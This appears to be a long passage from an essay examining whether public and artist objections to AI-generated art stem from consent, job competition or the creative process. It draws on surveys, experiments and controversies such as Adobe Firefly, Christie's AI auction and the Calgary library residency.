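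Professionals ended up more positive than hobbyists, at about 8 against 6, and less worried about demand. This is the opposite of what the income version of the scarcity explanation would predict, but the comparison included only five professionals and three hobbyists. The professionals may also have accepted the tool because their employers expected them to use it.

The interviews are more helpful than the scores. *Where Does the Human End?* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that consent was especially prominent in 2022, credit became important as painters began mixing AI into their own work, and complaints about pay intensified last. In 2022, one illustrator said that AI borrowing her drawings without asking was "stealing my future opportunities", a complaint about both consent and competition. By 2024 she was generating backgrounds with AI and found it extremely convenient. In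 2025 she complained that she produced far more pictures for about the same money.

Her case shows that someone can object to how an AI tool was trained and still use it. A sceptic could say that she abandoned her principle once the tool became useful, but that seems a little harsh. Painters in the study described colleagues and clients who treated AI as standard, and she could have lost work by refusing.

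The low scores for worry about demand also look odd because five of the 14 painters interviewed in 2025 reported lower pay, fewer opportunities or unemployment. Perhaps they no longer saw this as a future risk because it had already happened.

Complaints about quality changed the most. In 2022 painters called generated pictures "garbage" and "soulless", and one said calling them creative was an insult to years of training. A year or two later, some of the painters were saving generated pictures as references or admitting they were impressed. If "soulless" had meant only that no person made the picture, better software shouldn't have made a difference, so some of the early complaints were probably about bad pictures. But by 2025 six of the 14 found the polished results monotonous.

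The hobbyist who had been angriest in 2022, a design student, felt differently by 2025. He had spent years practising skills that AI could now match in seconds, and said, "I'm not even angry. I just don't know where I fit." People who don't make a living from a skill can feel this way when it stops being scarce, but he seems to have been bewildered rather than blaming anyone.

### The British consultation

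The largest set of responses comes from a British government consultation that ran from December 2024 to February 2025. It received 11,520 responses, 10,110 of them through an online portal, according to the government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The consultation offered four options for copyright and AI training. The government preferred the one that would let companies train on copyrighted works unless the owner opted out, with more transparency about what they used.

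The National Law Review reports that 88% of the online respondents wanted to require licences in all cases, 7% wanted no change to the law, and 3% backed the government's option, an opt-out. The law firm Osborne Clarke says the opt-out was no longer the government's preferred approach by March 2026.

These figures don't estimate what the British public thinks, or even what British artists think. Anyone could respond, and the National Law Review describes a well-coordinated campaign by rights holders. Such a campaign affects who responds, though it doesn't make the responses insincere. Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI* reports that the government attributed the result partly to the large number of creators who responded, and that technology companies favoured the options that would have loosened the law.

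Even a perfect sample wouldn't have separated the two explanations, because artists with either motive would support licensing. Rejecting the opt-out also fits both motives. Someone who cares about consent will say that silence isn't agreement, and someone protecting her fees will see that a company could build a good generator from the pictures of people who never opted out.

### People with no commissions to lose

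Most people don't sell pictures, so their objections can't easily come from lost fees. In a small survey described in Scientific American's *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, researchers asked people to name their favourite work of art, which could be a novel, a musical or a television show. They then asked how people would feel if they learned that AI had generated it with no humans involved. More than 62% said they would like it less, 32% said their feelings wouldn't change, and nearly 5% said they would like it more.

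In this question the work stays the same, and there is no mention of training data or jobs. The answers therefore fit the process objection best, although a fan of *The Starry Night* might also be disappointed to learn that it was no evidence of van Gogh's skill. Some people may have assumed that the AI had learned from artists without permission. A person could also like a picture less without thinking that someone did wrong by making it, or without having any opinion about Stable Diffusion.

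For *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, Lima and Redmiles (2024) ran an AI art competition with 432 laypeople, some of whom made images with a generator while others judged them. Participants thought that making the images took creativity and effort but not skill. They most often favoured giving authorship and copyright to the people who used the model and the artists whose work was used to train it.

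This is some of the better evidence that threatened professionals didn't simply invent the consent explanation. Laypeople with no artwork of their own to protect still thought the artists behind the training data had a claim to a share of the output, though that isn't quite the same as a right to refuse.

### Whether people know their own reasons

The competition also showed how interests can bias people's judgement. Participants favoured their own images when they rated quality, creativity and effort, particularly when the ratings decided who won real money. They may have been sincere, since it is easy to believe that one's own picture deserves the prize. An illustrator and a company both have much more at stake when they judge whether the company wronged her by training on her portfolio.

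People may also be wrong about what would satisfy them. An artist who says she objects only to the lack of consent may never have lost commissions to a generator trained on licensed work. Some surveys include a question about whether people would change their minds if AI art proved beneficial, but the answers are still predictions.

None of these studies had artists choose between a policy that protects consent and one that protects commissions, like the permission scheme and the tax in the book-cover example. That choice would help distinguish the two objections.

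## Experiments on what lowers people's opinion of AI art

Experiments can test what lowers people's opinion of AI art even if people don't know their own reasons. Researchers can show everyone the same picture, tell randomly chosen groups different things about it, and compare the ratings. If one group rates the picture lower, the difference probably comes from what the researchers told them.

Most of these experiments, though, measure how much people like or value a picture, not whether they think its makers did something wrong. Experiments on moral judgement are more relevant to the protests.

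### What an AI label changes

People don't seem to mark AI art down because of how it looks. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025) paired 50 lesser-known works by famous artists with 50 pictures in similar styles from the generator DALL·E 2. They showed the pairs without labels to 127 people and asked which picture they liked more. People tended to choose the AI-generated one. According to the preprint, the researchers mixed in random pairs to hide the purpose of the experiment. But another 137 people who tried to spot the AI picture did better than chance, so some people in the first group may have suspected which pictures were AI-generated. The result might also have been different if the researchers had used the artists' best works.

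The preference reverses when people think they know who made the picture. In *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025) recruited 470 Americans online and divided them into three groups. Each person saw one of three pictures and rated how beautiful and moving it was on a seven-point scale. One group of 159 read that the picture was by Mika J. Baker, born in 1956 and educated at Dartmouth College, and another of 157 read that AI had made it. Baker was fictional, and all three pictures came from Midjourney. The average rating was 4.93 for pictures credited to Baker and 4.32 for those credited to AI.

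The difference is 0.47 standard deviations, which is noticeable, but the two groups' ratings overlap a lot. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who believed in Baker would give the higher rating about 63% of the time.

The experiment doesn't show whether the AI label lowered the ratings or Baker's short biography raised them, because nobody rated a picture without a label. The biography may explain part of the difference, because people who thought they had seen Baker's picture felt more positive about careers in art (5.89 on a seven-point scale) than a third group of 154 people who saw no picture (5.47). The group with the AI label, at 5.63, didn't clearly differ from either. Malecki and colleagues hadn't planned the comparison between Baker's group and the group that saw no picture, so it needs repeating.

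PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* describes Alwin de Rooij's analysis of earlier research. In that analysis, knowing that AI was involved had a small negative effect on how people perceived basic features such as colour and shape. It had a moderate effect on judgements about meaning, which include what the artist intended and how much skill the work took.

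### Effort, human uniqueness and the artist's hand

People often use the work that went into something as a guide to how good it is. Psychologists call this the effort heuristic, after a 2004 paper of that name by Justin Kruger and colleagues. Kruger's team asked people to rate a poem, a painting or a suit of armour. People rated it as better and more valuable if they believed it had taken longer to make. The effect was stronger when quality was hard to judge, as it often is with art.

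This could explain why the AI label lowers people's opinion of a picture, since a picture that took ten seconds shows little effort to admire. There is some direct support for this. *Humans versus AI* asked people to rate pictures for liking, beauty, profundity and worth, and found that the size of the bias against AI depended on which of these they were rating. According to Dolan (2023), in *New psychology research reveals why people prefer human-created artwork to AI-created artwork*, the story people saw behind a picture and the effort they thought it had taken both played a crucial part.

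But people who are told that AI made a picture learn both that it took little effort and that no person drew it, so they may rate it lower for either reason.

An experiment by the psychologist Ellen Winner comes closer to separating them, although it didn't involve AI. According to Behavioral Scientist's *When Robots Paint*, her team told people that a copy of an artwork was by the original artist, the artist's assistant or a forger. People valued the forgery least, but they also valued the assistant's copy less than the artist's own, although the two were otherwise indistinguishable, would sell for the same price and raised no moral problem. Copying a picture is presumably about as much work for an assistant as for the artist. Winner thinks the remaining difference comes from knowing that the picture "was touched by the hand and the mind of the artist".

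If Winner is right, some of the objection to AI art has nothing to do with effort and would apply to any generator, even if the user had spent forty hours working with it. This gives the process objection some experimental support, but the support is limited, because a preference for one person's handiwork over another's doesn't show how people compare handmade work with generated work. Winner also calls the belief "mystical" and "magical", so she isn't offering it as a good reason to value one copy over the other.

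Another explanation is that people play down AI art to protect their belief that creativity is special to humans. Kobe Millet and colleagues drew this conclusion in *Defending Humankind* (2023) from four experiments with 1,708 people. People rated the same artwork as less creative and felt less awe when they thought AI had made it. The effect was larger among those who believed that only humans can be creative.

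A simpler explanation is that people who already believe machines can't be creative apply that belief consistently, and so find less creativity in a picture they think a machine made. They needn't feel threatened to do this. To show that people are defending themselves, researchers would have to change how threatened they feel and then check whether their ratings of AI art change too.

Malecki and colleagues did nearly the reverse, showing people a picture and then measuring two kinds of threat. Realistic threat covered practical worries, such as AI causing job losses, and identity threat covered the worry that AI challenges what it means to be human. Both were about the same in all three groups, so looking at one AI picture didn't make people feel more threatened. That doesn't rule out Millet's explanation, because people could have felt threatened before the study and rated the picture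 lower for that reason.

If they had, those who felt more threatened should have liked the AI-labelled picture less. People who felt more realistic threat did like it less, with a correlation of about −0.25, but the correlation for identity threat was only −0.12, which could easily be chance. Among people who thought Baker had made the picture, realistic threat had no clear connection with liking. So dislike of AI-labelled art went together with worry about jobs somewhat more than with worry about human uniqueness, as we would expect from the scarcity explanation.

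That is weak evidence, however, because a correlation of that size accounts for only about 6% of the variation in ratings. People also answered the questions about threat after seeing the picture, so enjoying it may have made them feel less threatened.

*Beyond ethics and aesthetics* (Dolese, 2026) offers a theory of why people get angry at AI art as well as why they rate it low. The theory is that people value an artwork by working out how a person got from an idea to the finished object. When they can't do this with a generated picture, they are angry that their expectation was broken and uneasy that a machine is imitating something human. The theory predicts less hostility when viewers can see what a person contributed, as when an artist uses AI as one tool among several.

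It is less clear why people should be angry when they can't trace a picture to its maker. Most people don't know who designed the pattern on their curtains, and they don't mind. Dolese could reply that nobody presents curtains as art. In that case, though, an honest label should remove much of the anger, as with signalling.

### Moral judgements after learning how generators work

Ionela Bara, who studies the psychology and neuroscience of art, asked people whether anyone had done something wrong, which the experiments described so far did not. Bara describes three experiments of 100 people each in Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*.

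In the first experiment, people saw 20 landscapes and 20 portraits that DALL-E 3 had made in imitation of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half first read a short text explaining that the AI learns from a large dataset of art images with descriptions, such as the artist's name, and then makes new images from requests, which can also name an artist. The other half read nothing. Everyone rated how morally acceptable it was to produce such pictures with AI, to earn money or prestige from them, and to label them as conventional art. Those who had read the text rated these uses less acceptable, especially earning money or prestige.

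This looks like support for the consent explanation, since learning about training made people more critical. But the text never mentions permission, and people could have reacted to several things in it:

- They may have assumed that nobody asked the artists.
- They may have concluded that the user did very little, and so didn't deserve money or praise.
- They may have thought that typing an artist's name to get his style is a kind of copying, with or without permission.

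The larger drop for money and acclaim fits both explanations, because it is just as natural to object to profiting from other people's work as to profiting from almost no work. The choice of Sorolla complicates things further because he died in 1923 and could neither give permission nor lose a commission, although participants may not have known that.

Another weakness is that the comparison group read nothing, so some of the effect might come from reading any explanation at all, or from guessing that the researchers expected criticism. However, information doesn't generally make people harsher about art. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review of this research, finds that learning about an artist's ideas or skill tends to increase non-experts' interest in human work.

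A small change to the text would make the result much more informative. One group could read that the company had asked every artist and all had agreed, a second that it had asked none of them, and a third only how the software works. If moral acceptability recovered in the first group, consent would be the likely reason. If it stayed low, people would be objecting to something else about the process.

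It is also unclear whether the text changed how attractive people found the pictures. Bara's magazine article reports that aesthetic appeal stayed the same, but the abstract of *AI Contextual Information Shapes Moral and Aesthetic Judgements of AI-Generated Visual Art* reports that the text reduced both moral acceptability and aesthetic appeal, in contexts such as earning money and gaining status as art. The two accounts agree on the moral result, so that result is safer to rely on.

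In the second experiment, Bara's team told people that some of the AI pictures had been praised, exhibited or sold. This had no clear effect on moral judgements. Bara had expected success to make the pictures seem more acceptable. The result also bears on scarcity, because if people condemn AI art for replacing artists, learning that it sells should have made them more critical. The test is weak, however, because the team did not say that a human artist had lost the sale, and praise from experts might have offset any resentment.

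The third experiment measured quick associations. People had to press a button when a picture and its labels matched, such as an AI-generated painting with "AI art" and "good", and hold back when they didn't. Bara and colleagues found no reliable tendency to link human art with good things and AI art with bad ones, and they concluded that people learn moral resistance to AI art over time. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, since having people read a text for a minute can't show how opinions form over years. But the result counts against the idea that most people find AI art instinctively repellent.

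### Whether buyers care if the artist gets paid

Someone who thinks artists deserve a share should be willing to pay a little more for a picture when artists receive that share. *Generative AI and Artists* (Wang, Bell and colleagues, 2023) tested this with hypothetical purchases.

Two hundred people first chose between T-shirts with AI-generated designs at different prices. Their choices gave an estimate of how much extra an average buyer would pay for a design in a particular artist's style. The style of Alphonse Mucha, the Art Nouveau illustrator, added $7.52. Frida Kahlo's seemed to lower the value by $2.71, though the true effect could be zero.

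A further 168 people then chose between AI-generated prints for their walls, at prices from $14.99 to $49.99. Each print came with one of four statements: the artist whose style the AI had used got no compensation, got a percentage of each sale, or got a flat fee for letting the AI learn the style, or the AI had used no artist's style. On average, buyers would pay $4.67 more for a print in an artist's style. They also valued prints more if the artist got a percentage of each sale, and if the AI had used nobody's style. They seemed to value prints slightly more with a flat fee than with no payment, but the difference could have been due to chance.

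These buyers had no commissions to lose, so their preference for royalties is hard to explain as self-protection. The preference suggests that ordinary people think an artist has some right to a share of what a generator earns from her style. In the accompanying survey, 87% agreed that an artist should get fair compensation if AI uses her style to create new art.

Wang and colleagues varied payment without saying whether the artist had agreed, so their experiment doesn't show whether buyers cared about permission. The flat fee comes closest to buying permission in advance, and it made no clear difference. Buyers may want artists to share in the profits more than they want companies to ask, or a percentage of each sale may just have sounded more generous than a single fee. The value buyers put on prints that used no artist's style could reflect respect for artists who had never agreed, or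 a wish for something original.

Real buyers may also behave differently. Nobody in the study spent money, and the statement about compensation sat next to the price, where it was hard to miss. A shopper who sees only a nice print on a website might never think about the artist. Since every print was AI-generated, the study can't show whether a royalty would persuade someone who wants a picture by a person to buy an AI-generated one instead.

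### Objections that ignore consequences

Some opponents of AI art say they would still object even if it did a great deal of good. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys of representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, 6% to 44% of respondents opposed it outright. Most of those opponents gave answers that psychologists treat as signs of a moral conviction. They said that benefits wouldn't change their minds, that using AI in that way a little was as wrong as doing it a lot, and that it would be wrong everywhere.

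An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* lists art, along with AI companions and AI in law, as a use of AI that most opponents rejected regardless of its risks and benefits. Outright opponents of AI art appear to be a minority of the public, but most of them wouldn't change their minds if shown evidence that it is useful.

The surveys also found that a single underlying attitude explained people's answers better than separate concerns about each use. Someone who thinks AI art is wrong will often disapprove of an AI lawyer or an AI girlfriend too. A person who worries about AI girlfriends isn't defending the value of drawing skill, and probably isn't thinking about whether illustrators consented to the use of their work. Some of the hostility to AI art may therefore be hostility to AI in general, which neither of the main explanations accounts for.

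Both explanations can partly account for this. Chatbots also learn from work that people never agreed to share, and legal software threatens lawyers' jobs, so someone who cares about consent or employment in general would object to several uses. To tell these possibilities apart, the surveys would need to include a use that raises neither concern.

Moral opposition also predicted behaviour. The researchers invited people back 75 and 573 days later to do a task in which using AI was to their advantage. For each standard deviation higher that people had scored on moral opposition, they used AI 42% less. This makes it harder to dismiss the survey answers as just talk, although the result concerns reluctance to use AI in general, not reactions to pictures.

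More contentiously, the early version suggests that people have moral feelings about AI first and find reasons for them afterwards. In the later version, people with moral objections typically gave practical arguments. That might be rationalisation, but people also choose arguments that they think will persuade someone else. For example, someone who opposes executing even the guilty may talk about wrongful convictions to a supporter of the death penalty. Her concern about wrongful convictions is sincere, but it isn't her only reason.

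It isn't irrational to oppose something regardless of its benefits. Most people oppose testing drugs on patients without their consent, and would still oppose it if it were shown to produce better drugs. The consent objection to AI art has the same form. If a company wrongs an artist by using her work without asking, the pleasure millions of people get from the pictures doesn't undo the wrong. Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, one of the researchers, accepts that a principled objection to AI could be reasonable. But in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), she asks whether it actually is, given what we know about AI and about how people come to see things as moral issues.

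One way to find out what principle an objection rests on is to change the facts that the principle depends on. People who oppose drug trials without consent drop their objection when the patients agree. Similarly, people who call AI art theft can be asked whether they would object to a generator trained on licensed work. Asking about benefits can't separate the possible motives, because people who object to the lack of consent and people who object to the process would both say that benefits make no difference. An illustrator who cares only about her income might say the same, since benefits to other people wouldn't replace it.

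Most people's resistance to AI at work weakens when AI gets better. Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. People rated each job twice, once with AI as it is now and once imagining AI that did the job better than humans and at lower cost. The share of occupations the public supported automating rose from 30% in the first rating to 58% in the second. A small group of jobs, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, stayed off-limits however good the AI was.

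People were more willing to see a worker replaced when the machine was better and cheaper, even though such a machine is a bigger threat to the worker. The general public therefore doesn't seem to object to displacement itself. We can't tell from this what the workers themselves would say, because few people would have been rating their own job.

Illustration doesn't obviously belong with the off-limits jobs, which tend to involve caring for people, emotional labour, public speaking or spiritual leadership, but some kinds of art might. In *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs*, Riley advises companies to consider where the public most values a "personal touch". That touch matters more in a portrait of someone's late father than in a picture for a cereal box.

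The survey is also more reliable for the whole labour market than for any single job. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reproduces the abstract, which reports 23,570 ratings, or about 25 for each occupation. With so few ratings per occupation, the estimated share of people who would accept AI illustrators could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

### An experiment that would separate consent from competition

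None of these experiments varies consent and competition separately. Bara's text described training without mentioning permission, and Wang and colleagues varied payment. Lima and Redmiles modelled their competition on a juried show and didn't design it to test what happens when a generator takes work away from artists who did or didn't agree to train it.

A suitable experiment could randomly assign people to read one of four descriptions of the same generator. In two, the company used only the work of artists who gave permission, and in the other two it used artists' work without asking anyone. Within each pair, one description says the generator makes book covers for publishers who used to hire illustrators, and the other says it makes pictures for teachers' slides that would otherwise have had none. Everyone sees the same pictures and rates how wrong it was to make them.

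Artists can be paid without having consented, so payment has to stay the same in every condition to separate the effect of consent from that of compensation. Every artist could receive $300, whether or not the company had asked first.

A fifth group should read that a volunteer drew the teachers' pictures by hand. Comparing its ratings with those for the same pictures attributed to a generator would show how much objection remains when the generator has permission and replaces nobody.

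The results might look like this, on a scale from 1 (not wrong at all) to 7 (extremely wrong). The numbers are invented.

| | Replaces paid illustrators | Replaces nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Company asked nobody | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Every artist agreed | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Volunteer drew the pictures | – | 1.5 |

Here permission lowers the objection rating by 1 point when the generator competes with illustrators for work, and by half a point when it doesn't. Competition raises the rating by 1.5 points without permission and by 1 point with it, so competition matters more than permission. The extra half point when a generator competes without permission would be resentment at companies using artists' work to replace them. People would still object 2 points more to a generator that has permission and doesn't compete with illustrators than to the volunteer, which neither consent nor competition can explain.

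The remaining 2 points could come from the lack of effort or from the lack of a person. To separate these, the researchers could tell some people that the volunteer made each drawing in five minutes and others that each took ten hours, and give the same two times for a person working with the generator. If the generated pictures recovered the lost points when people believed they took ten hours, effort would be the main problem. If people still rated them well below the five-minute drawings, they would be objecting to the machine.

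The experiment would need more people than most of those above. Malecki and colleagues calculated that 128 people in two groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Testing whether permission matters more when artists lose work takes more people because it compares two differences, each with its own error. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the extra half point in the table is a third of a standard deviation, and detecting it would take about 280 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 1,130 in all.

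The experiment is worth running on working illustrators as well as the public, since the two groups may object for different reasons. The illustrators could read about a generator trained on portfolios like their own. Researchers could also give each participant a few dollars to keep or donate to a campaign against the company, so that objecting has a small cost. People who rate all four generators as equally wrong might still donate to the campaign against only one of them.

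## Reactions when the training data were licensed or the artist's own

Until someone runs that experiment, the closest substitutes are real cases in which a company had some permission to use its training pictures, or an artist supplied her own. If lack of consent explains the objections, these cases should have provoked little hostility. Most provoked a lot, though the permission was sometimes weaker than it looked.

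### Adobe Firefly

Adobe released its image generator Firefly in March 2023 and presented it as a responsible alternative to rivals that had scraped the web. According to its FAQ for contributors, Adobe trained the first commercial version on openly licensed pictures, pictures whose copyright had expired, and Adobe Stock, a marketplace where photographers and illustrators upload pictures for customers to license. Adobe Stock held about 300 million items in 2023.

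Adobe didn't ask Adobe Stock contributors for separate permission to train Firefly on their pictures. It relied on terms they had already accepted, which in the March 2022 version let Adobe use the pictures for "developing new features and services". Accepting platform terms is a doubtful form of consent, so the objection about consent is weaker for Firefly but still applies.

Several Adobe Stock contributors complained about Firefly in VentureBeat's *Adobe Stock creators aren’t happy with Firefly*. Dean Samed, a digital artist with over 2,000 images on the site, accepted that Adobe might have acted legally but thought its actions were neither ethical nor fair. "They're using our IP to create content that will compete with us," he said. Eric Urquhart had joined in 2012, when nobody uploading pictures was thinking about AI. Rob Dobi had spent 20 years photographing abandoned buildings, and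 found that Firefly could produce similar pictures from a request mentioning details such as peeling paint and a dirty floor. He said his photographs weren't selling as well as before.

The contributors said Adobe should have told them in advance and let them opt out. Opting out would have done almost nothing for Dobi's sales, because a model trained on everyone else's pictures could still generate an abandoned asylum. A wish to be asked therefore explains this demand better than a wish to protect income. But Samed was also selling his company because AI images had flooded the marketplace, and advance notice wouldn't have changed that.

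Adobe later began paying contributors a yearly bonus. Adobe (2023) said that its agreement already covered the training, but acknowledged that Firefly wouldn't exist without the people who had supplied the pictures. It paid the fourth bonus on 17 September 2026. Adobe decides the amount, which depends on the pictures it considered for training over a twelve-month period and how many licences those pictures sold in that period. A contributor who loses customers to Firefly therefore gets a smaller bonus too. Adobe still offers no way to opt out.

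The first two bonuses didn't satisfy the contributor who posted *Contributors cannot opt out of AI/ML training* (2025) on Adobe's forum. The contributor complains that Adobe never asked, and that Firefly competes with the pictures it was trained on. The contributor also counts about 162 million AI-generated pictures among the site's 197 million illustrations, or 82%. Those pictures came from many generators, so the figure shows how crowded the marketplace had become, not how many sales Firefly took. If Adobe introduced an opt-out, contributors who care only about permission should stop complaining even if their sales kept falling.

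Bloomberg Government's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (2024) revealed that Adobe had trained Firefly partly on AI-generated pictures, including some from Midjourney, one of the rivals it was criticising. People had uploaded the pictures to Adobe Stock, and Adobe had never made their use in training clear in its publicity. Shibu's *Adobe's Firefly Image Generator Was Partially Trained on AI Images From Midjourney* reports Adobe's reply that they made up only about 5% of the training images, and that the people who uploaded them also received bonuses. The Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024) notes that Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor at Harvard, thought training on these pictures undermined the idea that Firefly was different from competing services.

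A social media post quoted by Creative Bloq claimed that many of the AI pictures still carried the artists' names that users had typed to make them, including the names of artists who were suing Stability AI. If so, someone could have typed an artist's name into Midjourney, uploaded the result and collected a bonus, while the artist got nothing. Under the consent explanation, an illustrator who has never uploaded a picture to Adobe Stock should have no complaint about Firefly, but after 2024 she could reasonably suspect that Firefly had been trained on imitations of her work.

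### Christie's first AI auction

A model trained on an artist's own photographs doesn't depend on a disputed contract. Christie's included at least one work made with such a model in *Augmented Intelligence*, its first auction of AI art, which ran from 20 February to 5 March 2025. About 6,500 people signed an open letter calling on Christie's to cancel the auction (van Heerden, 2025, *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art*). The signatories complained that it encouraged AI companies' "mass theft of human artists' work".

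That charge didn't fit every lot. Sofia Crespo and Anna Ridler used photographs they had taken on trips to South America. Refik Anadol's data painting used 1.2 million images from satellites and the International Space Station. Harold Cohen, a pioneer of computer art, died in 2016, six years before Stable Diffusion came out. Cancelling the auction would have stopped these sales along with the others.

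The signers may have opposed all AI art, whatever it was trained on, but they may also not have known how each work was made, or have found it simpler to demand cancellation than to go through 34 lots. A letter asking Christie's to withdraw only the works made with scraped pictures would have been more revealing, because someone who objected only to theft could have signed it without opposing the sale of Crespo's and Ridler's works.

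Anadol blamed the reaction on "lazy critic practices and doomsday hysteria". That may be a fair defense of his own piece, but it doesn't cover work made with a generator trained on scraped pictures. Van Heerden argues more carefully that dismissing all computer-generated work on principle overlooks the artists who try to use AI fairly. Such dismissal also gives artists less reason to try, since they will face the same protest either way.

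The auction is a poor test of the scarcity explanation, because the person who paid $277,200 for Anadol's piece was unlikely to have hired a freelance illustrator instead. Artists could still resent the auction's prestige. Christie's sold 28 of the lots for a total of $728,784, and Anadol's piece accounted for 38% of that. Crespo and Ridler's work sold for $10,080, below its estimate of at least $15,000. Its buyer doesn't seem to have paid much extra for its unobjectionable data, though a single sale is weak evidence about buyers in general.

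### The Calgary residency

In February 2026, Calgary Public Library advertised a ten-week residency, paying up to $8,000, for an artist who used AI "ethically as a collaborative partner". Hundreds of people commented on the announcement, most of them hostile local creatives (LiveWire Calgary, *Local creatives criticize Calgary Public Library’s AI artist-in-residence program*, 2026). A petition against the residency gathered nearly 3,000 signatures, and the mayor called the residency a "terrible idea" (Heer, *The Work of Art in the Age of Infinite Production*, 2026).

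People objected before the library had chosen an artist, so they couldn't know what model the artist would use. It could have been one trained entirely on the artist's own drawings. One commenter wrote that using AI to make art was "still stealing from real artists" however many regulations surrounded it. An artist using a model trained only on her own drawings wouldn't be taking anyone else's work. Either the commenter didn't believe such a model was possible, or "stealing" meant something broader, such as taking other artists' job opportunities.

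The petition *Stop the Calgary Central Library from Hosting an "AI Collaborative Artist" Residency* lists theft of intellectual property, the displacement of workers, privacy and the environment among the reasons to sign, and describes generative AI as a threat to "the creative act itself". Jordan Wieben, a children's artist and former artist in residence, ran the petition. In *AI Does Not Have to Be "Inevitable"*, Wieben (2026) grants that training a model only on one's own pictures or public-domain material reduces the harm of intellectual property theft, but calls the result "an illusion of moral adoption".

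Wieben had other objections that such a model would not resolve. AI would still use a lot of energy, and its output would still compete with local artists for attention, gallery space and residencies. An artist who could afford the computers to run a private model probably didn't need a publicly funded residency. Wieben was also afraid that children would use AI to avoid the boredom and frustration of learning to draw. In Wieben's view, artists find their own voice by trying and failing to imitate what inspires them.

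The illustrator Serena Williamson was less absolute. She told LiveWire Calgary that if the library wanted to deal with AI, it had to be "super specific" and hold artists accountable. She also wished the library had consulted local artists before announcing anything.

Her second complaint involves a different kind of consent. In May the library held a public discussion about AI and the arts, and Heer noticed that panelists and questioners kept using the word "consent". Much of this was about training, but Heer also connects it with people's frustration at having new technology imposed on them, such as thermostats that need software updates. A company could get permission from every artist in its training data without giving anyone in Calgary a say in what their library promotes. The petition demanded that the library halt the programme until it had consulted the city's artists. So people can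 sincerely complain about a lack of consent and still not be satisfied by a licensed model.

One objector quoted in The Reflector's *The Calgary Public Library’s new AI art residency sparks controversy* came close to defending scarcity openly. This person said a library should make things accessible through knowledge, but didn't think art "should fall into that". The objector may only have meant that people have to learn art by practising it.

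The library chose Paul Freeman, who had been making wall-sized collages with photocopiers since the 1990s. With help from the AI model Claude, he built a program that divides a picture into tiles and enlarges each one, while he approves or rejects the variations. According to LiveWire Calgary's *Calgary Public Library’s AI artist’s controversial residency draws to a close* (2026), the program uses material from the internet, so the residency didn't remove the complaint about training. Freeman considers AI art ethical if it is original and intentional, and compares AI to paint. This view answers people who think he isn't really making anything, but not people who think someone should have asked the artists whose work trained the model.

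Wieben's attitude softened before anyone outside the library knew who the artist was. In *Final Update*, Wieben (2026) reported feeling "less certain than when I began" after meeting library staff and attending the discussion. Wieben still thought that AI was harmful and the residency a mistake, but praised the librarians for wanting to bring ethical values to the technology. The librarians had listened to the objections, though they hadn't changed how AI companies get their data.

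### Two disputes in Belfast

In December 2025, the Vault artists' collective banned AI-generated work from its Christmas market in Belfast. The organisers argued that AI cannibalises the work of low-paid creatives, according to The Star's *Belfast artists ban 'cannibalising' AI art at festive market* (2025). "Cannibalises" fits both main explanations, because it can mean feeding on artists' pictures or eating into their sales. But the ban covered AI-generated products in general, so it would apparently have excluded prints from a stallholder who had trained a model on her own drawings.

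The following summer, the photography gallery Belfast Exposed showed AI-generated pictures by Johnny Sheridan, a former psychologist who had recently completed an art degree. In one, a man looks down at a green-haired woman lying in a foam-lined box labelled "Galatea", the name of the statue that comes to life in the Greek myth of Pygmalion. May (2026) reports in *Everyone in this AI art row has a point* that Chloe Austin and Brendan Harkin thought AI work had no place in a photography gallery. The chief executive, Deirdre Robb, defended the pictures as satire.

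Austin and Harkin's objection would apply equally to an image from a generator trained on licensed data and to an oil painting. It appears to concern what a photography gallery is for, although photographers also have an interest in keeping the wall space for themselves.

Sheridan defended the pictures by saying that they took far more than pressing a button. In Digital Camera World's *It took far more than pressing a button*, a photographer agreed, and accepted that going back and forth with an AI until it renders an idea is a form of creativity. But the photographer still hated the thought of making images this way and wanted generative AI to disappear. If the photographer's main complaint were a lack of effort, conceding Sheridan's effort should have softened it. The article mentions other reasons for disliking AI but doesn't discuss them.

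### Brandon Sanderson's argument

The fantasy novelist Brandon Sanderson thinks he would object to AI art even if nobody's work had gone into it without permission. He explained why in *The Hidden Cost of AI Art* (Sanderson, 2026), a speech he gave at his company's 2025 convention and published the following January. He first worries that he is repeating the mistake of the film critic Roger Ebert, who declared in 2010 that video games could never be art. He then tries to work out what bothers him by ruling out the usual answers.

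Sanderson dislikes AI's economic and environmental effects, but would still object to AI art if the technology used few resources. He also dislikes how companies trained their models, but says "even if it were trained using no copyrighted work, I'd still be concerned". He doesn't generally oppose machines replacing people. He admires John Henry, who in American folklore beats a steam drill at cutting a railway tunnel and dies from the effort, but he would choose the drill. Poor quality doesn't explain his objection either, since in a blind test he couldn't tell which passage was by the novelist Robin Hobb and which was by AI.

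Sanderson considers Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* who paints, writes poems and tries to tell jokes. He would applaud Data's art if Data were real, because Data makes it in order to grow.

Sanderson's first novel, which he began at 19 and wrote by hand, was "truly awful". He believes anyone in his audience could get a better one from a language model today. He wrote four more before *Elantris*, the book in which he first became the author he wanted to be. If a model had produced those early manuscripts, they might have been better books, but he wouldn't have learned to write *Elantris*. He therefore calls a finished book "a receipt" for the work of learning, and says that "the process of creating art makes art of you". Someone who asks a language model for a story skips the difficulties that would have changed her, and the model isn't changed by writing it.

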